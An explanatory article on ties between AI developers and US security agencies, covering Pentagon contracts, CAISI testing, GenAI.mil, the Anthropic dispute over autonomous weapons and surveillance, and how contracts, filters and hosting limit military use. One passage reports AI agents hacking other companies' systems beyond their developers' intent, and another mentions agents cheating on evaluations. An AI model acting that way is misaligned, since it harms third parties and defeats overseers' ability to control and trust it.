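# AI developers and state security: military work, safety testing, access and the separation of civilian roles

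## What ties an AI developer to state security?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) deal regularly with state security agencies. They sell models to armed forces and intelligence services, give unreleased models to government testers, and sometimes let a government influence who else may use a model. State security here means the armed forces, the intelligence services and any other agency whose job is to defend a state.

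Governments need AI companies because the companies own the technology. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis on US defence contracts, contrasts AI with military technologies that grew out of security needs and federal money. Commercial firms pay for most AI development and build for civilian customers. A defence ministry that wants the best models therefore has to agree on terms with a company, which may refuse or attach conditions.

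### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos, from the US company Anthropic. TechTarget, a trade publication, described it as able to discover and exploit software flaws autonomously. This ability is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A hospital's technicians could use it to find and patch flaws in their own network, and an intelligence service could use it to break into someone else's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares advanced models, as dual-use technology, with sensors, lasers and avionics, which states already control under an export agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

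A usage policy is a developer's published or contractual rule on what customers may do with its models, such as a ban on using them to run weapons that fire without human approval. Safeguards are technical measures (training, filters and monitoring) that make a model refuse or block certain requests, for example for instructions on making a nerve agent. Safeguards can miss uses that the contract forbids or block uses that it allows, so a state customer may have to negotiate over both the policy and the safeguards.

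Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities before its release. The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Donald Trump's directive that agencies stop using the words "artificial intelligence", as described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these versions shows what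 the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, whereas testing with the safeguards in place mostly shows how good they are.

### Deployment, testing and access

The most familiar tie is deployment, in which a state buys a model and uses it. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, directs US security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that staff throughout the agencies can use the strongest frontier models.

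Testing can tie a developer to state security without a sale. The developer gives the state access to a model, and the state examines it and reports back. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026, allow for testing in classified environments. Evaluators from across the government may take part, so some may come from non-civilian agencies even though CAISI itself is civilian. The evaluators give regular feedback through an interagency group of experts on AI and national security.

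Access is the loosest tie and perhaps the hardest to see from outside. A state can influence who else may have a model by helping the developer choose its early customers or by ordering it to restrict access. For example, the Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

A developer can have one of these ties without the others. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic renegotiated the agreement under which CAISI tests its models early, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). Meanwhile a different department, the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War), was trying to get rid of Anthropic's models. It had designated the company a supply chain risk, a finding that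 a supplier endangers government systems, after Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons.

All three ties can also apply to a single model. Executive Order 14409, signed by Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out one way this would happen. Suppose a developer is training a model that is unusually good at hacking.

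1. The developer asks the federal government whether the model is a "covered frontier model", the order's term for one whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence and code-breaking agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The benchmark is classified.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else outside the company.
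3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. Homeland Security officials help public agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to obtain cybersecurity tools, covered frontier models among them where appropriate. The presidential memorandum adds the national security workforce to the list of intended users.

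The first two steps involve testing, the third access and the fourth deployment. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as a licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised the testing framework by early August. Outsiders would struggle to tell how many models have gone through this process, because the threshold is secret.

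### Five things a government can be

A government may have five roles at once in its dealings with AI developers, each with its own goal: setting the standard that a model has to meet, testing the model, buying it, using it, and promoting the industry that makes it.

| Function | What its holder wants | Who holds it in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | A line that separates dangerous models from the rest | The NSA for covered frontier models; CAISI, with industry, for voluntary standards |
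| Running the test | An accurate result, whoever dislikes it | CAISI for unclassified tests; the NSA and partner agencies for classified ones |
| Buying | A fair price and terms that leave room for many uses | The Pentagon and other agencies |
| Using | A capable model that seldom refuses | Armed forces, intelligence services, civilian agencies |
| Promoting the industry | Growth and foreign sales for domestic companies | The White House, the Commerce Department and CAISI itself |

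The NSA has a fairly clear conflict of interest under the executive order. Its director both shapes the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside party with the right expertise can catch a mistake. The agency is also part of the Pentagon, which wants to use the models. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to spend the review window probing models for both offensive and defensive cyber applications. These aims can conflict, because an official looking for dangers has reason to warn software makers about a weakness the model has found, while an official looking for a weapon has reason to keep it secret.

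Buying and testing can also interfere with each other. TechTarget raises the question of whether a voluntary review will stay voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Such a company could feel pressure to take part without being threatened, because it suspects that the customer will remember who cooperated.

CAISI both tests AI models and promotes US interests. According to its mission statement on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations of models that may threaten national security. It also represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works towards US "dominance" of international standards. A harsh finding about an American model would make the second role harder. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the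 US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials also told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the technology industry. A White House official instead blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, in a report relayed by CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Neither account shows that anyone has altered a result.

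Some overlap is ordinary, though, and some of it is useful. AP points to the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and also sets the national standards. Few people object to its doing both. But it shares the crash data with the public, so outsiders can check its conclusions, and it does not need the cars for military operations. The comparison supports letting one body set standards and run tests, provided the results are published, but gives much less support to letting that body be a military user as well.

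There is also a practical reason for overlap. A useful test for weapons-related knowledge needs people who know about weapons, and many of them work for the agencies that would use the model. A separate body with its own laboratories and cleared staff costs money, and CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Even the Federation of American Scientists, which wants independent assessors, would choose them from research centres that already work under Pentagon contracts, and would leave the final decision to federal agencies. Buyers also ought to test what they buy. Complete separation is probably out of reach, so the remaining question is which functions do the most damage when combined in one body.

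Washington is moving towards combining civilian and security roles in AI. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported that the force's leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. A consumer regulator and two security officials therefore share responsibility for a body whose stated purpose is to promote American AI.

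### Safety and security

Safety means preventing any harm, including accidents, while security means protection against an adversary. Engineers speak of the safety of a bridge or a reactor because it might fail by accident, and airports have security because somebody might attack. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that Chinese has one word for both, *ānquán*. The Center, an advocacy group, was responding to the British government's decision to replace "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI testing institute.

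Whether testing is framed as security or safety determines which questions a tester asks. Someone concerned with security asks whether a terrorist could get a model to help with a biological weapon, or whether a foreign company has hidden a backdoor in its product. Someone concerned with safety also asks whether the model will do what its operators intend when nobody is attacking it, for example when it helps to run a water system or an electricity grid. The Center for AI Policy compared an exclusive focus on misuse to worrying only about an aeroplane's pilot and ignoring the condition of the aeroplane. The British institute had said that it would concentrate on harms with a clear perpetrator (biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse), which do not obviously include a model failing by itself.

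"AI security" can also mean protecting the model. The Congressional Research Service uses the phrase for defending AI systems against threats such as cyberattacks, while its example of AI safety is encoding human values in a model. An agency may therefore do a lot of security work, such as guarding data centres and preventing model theft, without learning anything about how the models behave.

In practice, safety and security overlap. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had hacked into other companies' systems. These security breaches resulted from a safety problem, since the agents had gone beyond what their developers wanted. A cyber capability benchmark of the kind Executive Order 14409 requires can show that a model is able to break into a network, but finding out whether it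 would do so unasked requires a separate test. A security mandate does not prevent anyone from running that test, and CAISI's research blog has covered cheating on evaluations of AI agents, which concerns how a model behaves more than who attacks it. The risk is that such work gets lower priority when money is short and the mission statement puts cyber, biological and chemical threats first.

### Two views of close ties

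Supporters of close ties argue that a government has a duty to defend the country, and that voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a company's board. If private firms own the best tools for attacking and defending computer networks, a government that keeps its distance leaves hospitals and banks with whatever protection those firms choose to sell. It may also leave its soldiers worse equipped than their opponents. Bowne cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, which concluded that the country risked falling behind its rivals. Supporters also argue that close ties can improve testing, because whether a model's answer would really advance a weapons programme can depend on secret facts, and a tester without clearance may be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a merely plausible one. AP reports that some also think a testing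 centre nearer to the president would gain prominence and perhaps funding. Finally, a state customer can set standards for the systems it buys. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for the systems that security agencies adopt to be reliable, controllable and lawful.

Critics reply that close ties change the civilian side of the relationship. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that civilian and military uses are unusually close in AI, so civilian research, including safety research, is easy to turn to military ends. They say defence money and shared facilities then begin to affect what researchers may publish, whom a department may hire and which foreign colleagues it may work with. They add that a rush to military use, especially in classified settings, encourages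 premature deployment. They give mechanisms and examples but do not measure how far the process has gone. They also accept that some collaboration is inevitable and want AI researchers to help write the rules for military systems. Secrecy weakens outside checks more directly. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, expects the review of frontier models under the executive order to work as a classified intelligence function, with even the meaning of "advanced cyber capabilities" decided within it. Academics and journalists would then have no published threshold to dispute.

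## How did AI developers come to work for armed forces?

Close ties between AI developers and armed forces are recent. In 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract after its staff protested, and OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024. By May 2026 both companies had agreed to put their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Google and Project Maven

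Google developed AI to analyse drone footage under a contract that was part of Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership. Dozens resigned the next month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later, on 7 June, it published its AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

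The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. One was weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was surveillance that violates international norms. The same document promised more work with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. Its wording left room for argument even about Maven. Software that labels objects in drone footage does not itself injure anyone, but an officer may use the labels to choose a target. Whether the software then "directly" facilitates an injury depends on how strictly one reads the word.

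### How the written rules changed

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version published that day prohibited users from harming themselves or others and from developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed it, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reproduced screenshots of both versions. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) still describes the revision only as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service.

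An OpenAI spokesman, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and needed a policy that allowed it to discuss such projects. He said that nobody, including the military, was allowed to use the models to develop weapons or injure people. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, still thought the change was significant. She read the old policy as ruling out military work and the new one as mainly requiring that the work be legal, and much of warfare is legal. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, expected OpenAI to support military operations while avoiding weapons in the narrow sense. She found that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it.

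It is unclear how much the old ban had prevented. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule against the Pentagon, and by the time the rule changed, US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork. Read literally, the ban covered routine procurement orders as well as weapons, so part of the revision probably brought the rule closer to existing practice.

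In February 2025, Google's *Responsible AI*, a company blog post, announced new AI principles built on three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The post does not mention the 2018 list of excluded applications, and none of the three tenets rules out weapons. Google promises in the post to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles contained nearly the same test for technologies that might cause harm, but they ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits. The 2025 post applies the test to all work, including weapons.

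OpenAI has since moved to a system in which it can grant exceptions to particular partners case by case. The usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids weapons development and use, as well as national security and intelligence purposes "without our review and approval". The rules for a defence ministry with a contract therefore depend on what it has negotiated, and differ from those for a member of the public who wants to design a munition.

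### The contracts of July 2025

By June 2025 OpenAI was preparing projects with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories and the defence industry. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, a veteran of the defence and intelligence agencies, was in charge of the projects.

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", or tasks for AI agents to carry out (CDAO, 2025). The office wanted the companies' staff as well as their software, for work that could range from combat and intelligence to office administration.

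A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under a contract. The Pentagon pays only for the work it orders, so a company with a $200 million ceiling may receive much less, and the four companies could not count on a combined $800 million. The CDAO's announcement gave no minimum.

*Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes the awards as two-year contracts to develop prototypes. US law lets the Pentagon buy prototypes through a flexible instrument called an "other transaction". Most of the standard clauses in ordinary federal contracts, on matters such as accounting and intellectual property, do not apply to it, so the two sides negotiate more of the terms themselves, including any limits on what the Pentagon may do with the model. If the prototype works, the Pentagon can often go on to full production without a new competition. The arrangement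 suits a software company that has never sold to an army and does not want to build an accounts department to do so.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. Staff saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and people in at least one army office wondered whether they had been hacked. In a memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to use AI "every single day". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports these events in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

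Adding other companies' models to GenAI.mil took longer than planned. On 9 February, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its model would join the platform. In June, it expected ChatGPT to debut in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived on 31 August after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but the company's dispute with the Pentagon ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

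All three models on the platform are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive but unclassified information. Most of the department's work is unclassified, and much of it is paperwork, such as planning documents, logistics, contracts and travel forms.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025 and that GenAI.mil had 1.5 million by June, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Growth then apparently levelled off, as the Pentagon's published figure was still 1.7 million two months later, when ChatGPT joined the platform. That is a little over half of the department's workforce of three million, but the official counts include everyone who has ever used the platform, even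 once.

How often people use it is a better measure. On 1 May the Pentagon reported 1.3 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. If that means 20 million to 99 million, the average user typed 15 to 76 prompts in all, or at most about one every other day. That is some way short of Hegseth's instruction, though a smaller group may use it heavily.

Accounts of what people gain from it also differ. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports that an agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to an army captain who leads a Pentagon task force on AI. His team built the agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, so the figure comes from the tool's makers. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, an unnamed official said that work that took four hours on government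 systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official also could not build agents on GenAI.mil, though the Pentagon had claimed in May that its users had deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Perhaps the official and the Pentagon meant different things by "agent", or the official had different permissions from those users.

### Onto the classified networks

Before the dispute, Claude was running on the classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a toolkit supplied by the defence software contractor Palantir. Claude's rivals have since replaced it there. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake whichever company had made the model.

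The Pentagon quickly found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI had held back from classified work because, by its own account, its safeguards were not ready, but it reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, as the Pentagon's relations with Anthropic were breaking down. On 1 May the Pentagon, under its War Department name, announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Their products could now run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems.

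The arrangements were less complete than the announcement suggested. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what, if anything, it was paying. Two months later, Senator Warren's office objected that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the contractual limits on misuse (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026).

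Michael said that by 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers, and that all the work on Palantir's system had moved months earlier. He also said that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. He was a party to the dispute and offered no test results.

### How a commercial model gets there

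A developer needs more than a contract to supply a model for secret work. An ordinary chatbot runs in its developer's data centres and answers over the internet, but a network that holds secrets cannot send questions there. Somebody has to run a copy of the model on computers that the government has approved for secret data, so a developer without an approved cloud needs a partner that has one. Of the eight companies in the May announcement, Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure suppliers, while OpenAI and Google make models.

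How a model is hosted affects what its developer can still see and change. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only arrangement in which the company runs its own filters alongside the model and can update them. OpenAI would not install the model on "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as one on a drone. A model on such a device could keep working without a connection to the cloud, and the developer would be much less likely to notice what it was doing.

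OpenAI's agreement provides for engineers with security clearances to work alongside the customer, and for cleared safety researchers to help improve the system. Few people in a commercial laboratory start out with a clearance, and colleagues without one cannot see the classified work. Developers also hire former defence officials. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary, now leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives in national security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

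Resale is a shorter route because it lets a developer reach soldiers without first becoming a defence contractor. An existing contractor already has the customer, the approved network and the military data, and it adds the model as a component. For example, an analyst working in Palantir's software gets answers from another company's model. The CDAO's July 2025 announcement describes the same kind of access through an Army workspace powered by a firm called Ask Sage. Microsoft, itself a major defence contractor, was reselling OpenAI's tools by January 2024. However, a contractor can also replace one developer's model with another's, and Anthropic's place in Maven went to its competitors within months.

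### Why they changed their minds

Money is the obvious explanation, but the first contracts look too small to have been a good reason to upset staff and customers. Palazzolo observed in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the week after OpenAI's revision of January 2024, that the narrower rule could open a lucrative market. Spread over two years, however, a ceiling of $200 million comes to at most $100 million a year. Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2024, 65 times the whole ceiling. Investment is not revenue, but the comparison gives an idea of the company's scale.

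A company might still accept a small contract in the hope of a large one. The Pentagon has three million potential users, and a successful prototype can lead to a much bigger order. The payments for the classified networks are also unknown. But Michael wants several suppliers at once, which limits what each can expect to earn. The published figures are evidence against immediate income as the main motive, but they don't show how much the companies hoped to earn later.

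The companies have referred to rivalry with other states in general terms. In a 2025 post, Google described a "global competition" for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that adversaries were building AI into their forces. Neither statement named China. The rivalry probably made military work easier to defend, but it does not explain the timing well, since China published its national plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, a year before Google withdrew from Maven.

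The war in Ukraine explains the timing only slightly better. OpenAI's ban on military use was still in place 22 months into Russia's full-scale invasion, and neither Google's 2025 post nor OpenAI's account of its agreement mentions the war. The war may have changed how engineers felt about armies, but company policies would not show that.

Conviction is harder to test, because a company that only wanted the money would make the same statements. OpenAI argued in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people, and that companies should inform the largest decisions about its use but not make them alone. A company's willingness to lose business over its principles is better evidence. Anthropic worked on classified networks before most of its rivals, then lost that work because it would not drop its limits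 on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its earlier work indicates that it did not object to military work as such, and its refusal suggests that revenue was not its only motive.

A change in the product explains much that these motives do not. In 2018 Google's engineers were developing technology for the Pentagon's drone footage, and they could refuse that job. In 2024 a hospital, a law firm and an army could all use the same chatbot, and the army wanted it mostly for office work. Google's principles said in both 2018 and 2025 that the company would consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building something specially. Once the product was general-purpose, a developer no longer had to make an effort to supply the military and instead had to make one to exclude it.

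The Pentagon moved against Anthropic in early 2026, after OpenAI and Google had revised their rules and all four companies had taken Pentagon contracts. Government pressure therefore cannot explain why the companies entered military work, though it may explain the terms on which they stayed. OpenAI said it signed its February agreement partly to "de-escalate" matters between the Pentagon and the AI companies. The eight companies in the May announcement had all seen the Pentagon act against Anthropic, which had refused to let it use its model for "all lawful purposes".

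## Who decides what a model may do in military hands?

Under a contract for "all lawful purposes", the Pentagon may use a model for anything the law allows, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. In an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), issued on 9 January, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it.

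The Pentagon put the demand to companies that already supplied it. The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original contract had no such clause, and that such explicit wording is unusual in defence contracts. OpenAI faced the same demand in its talks over GenAI.mil. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. xAI accepted the term for classified work too, Axios reported in *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

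### Anthropic's two exclusions

Anthropic would not accept the term without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive gave a different kind of reason for each exception in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run them, though he wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but the Pentagon had not taken up the offer. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, but objected on moral grounds to mass surveillance at home, which he considered incompatible with democratic values even where the law allows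 it.

Anthropic had already moved its position somewhat closer to the Pentagon's. Its existing usage policy had further restrictions, and the two sides were discussing how to loosen them, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026).

That article appeared on 13 February, when news organisations were reporting that US forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The Wall Street Journal reported this first, citing unnamed people, and said the military had accessed Claude through Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparing for it, but Axios could not confirm what the model did. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and it may have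 done the same in the raid, but that is a guess. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation.

What happened after the raid is disputed. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the raid involved its software, which the official took as a sign that the company might disapprove. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters. A raid by human soldiers would not obviously breach either exclusion, and thezvi wrote that Anthropic had no problem with it. But if a customer treats questions about use as disloyalty, the supplier will struggle to find out whether anyone is respecting its limits.

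Hegseth called Amodei to a meeting on 24 February, and a defence official told Axios beforehand that it would amount to an ultimatum. The Pentagon sent its "best and final offer" the next night. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that the new wording had "made virtually no progress" on either exclusion. He said the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and force the removal of the safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. He called the last two threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

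The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the news site Common Dreams. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. If both were right, the exceptions would have blocked nothing the Pentagon was doing or planning in February 2026. The dispute was about who would decide later, when the technology, the law or the people in charge might have changed.

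The two sides did not reach an agreement. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Anthropic then went to court.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). OpenAI announced three "red lines" against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also published some of the contract's clauses, which are narrower than the red lines.

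OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use the model for "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that Altman's description of the deal stayed close to this policy and did not go as far as Anthropic's ban.

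OpenAI says that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the contract by changing them. That would add a limit that existing law does not impose, because Hegseth's January strategy created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, and Directive 3000.09 is not a statute. But the published clauses give an issue date only for the directive, and none explicitly rules out applying later changes.

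The original surveillance terms ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. After what The Intercept (2026) described as widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stricter terms, which OpenAI published on 2 March. Under these terms, the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data the government has bought commercially. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

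The amended surveillance clause therefore appears to go beyond existing law, while the weapons clause mostly restates it. OpenAI also has technical protections that it does not present as legal requirements. It keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and supplies the model only through the cloud. On these grounds, OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check this because the government blacked out much of the contract material it released.

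### The terms for Google and xAI

Google amended its Pentagon contract on 27 April to allow classified work. According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), the Pentagon received API access, so its own software can send requests to the model. The Information, a technology publication, reported that the contract permits "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that this phrase came from a single anonymous source. It described the deal as having no exceptions for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

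Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Google's Pentagon contract, which says the company's models "should not be used" for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, observed that "should not" is different from "shall not". He reads the passage as a statement of Google's preferences that the company cannot enforce. Google says it remains committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

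Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's "full discretion". xAI accepted "all lawful use", but little else about its terms is public, and The Next Web found no apparent restrictions.

### Where a limit can bind

A developer can limit what a military may do with its model through the contract, the model's training, the filters around the model, how it hosts the model, or the work of its on-site staff. Control over these limits is divided between the developer and its customer.

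| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see a breach on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Both sides, by amendment | The customer; the developer only if staff, logs or a leak reveal it |
| Trained refusals | The developer, by retraining the model or supplying another version | The user, and cleared people who can read the logs |
| Filters | Whoever runs them, or whoever can give the operator instructions | Cleared people who receive the alerts |
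| Hosting | Both sides by contract; afterwards, whoever controls the machines | In a cloud, possibly the developer or cloud company; on the customer's own machines, probably only the customer |
| Cleared company engineers | The developer chooses them; the government grants and withdraws clearances | The engineers, for the work they are allowed to see |

OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke it, but the company would first have to find out about the breach. On the first day of the US war with Iran, an American air strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. The Intercept reports that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike. The Wall Street Journal had reported that US forces used Claude in the bombardment, including for "target identification". Neither exclusion clearly forbids this use if people check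 and approve the targets. But Anthropic would have to know what officers did with the model's answers to be sure that they had stayed within its terms.

A trained refusal takes effect as soon as someone makes a request. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes. But the refusal depends on what the model can tell from the request. An officer who asks a model to count the vehicles in a photograph could be studying traffic or compiling a target list.

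Filters are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. An operator can adjust them without retraining the model, so whoever controls them helps decide what the model may do. OpenAI says its filters and cloud hosting will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Under the terms reported for Google, the government can ask for looser filter settings.

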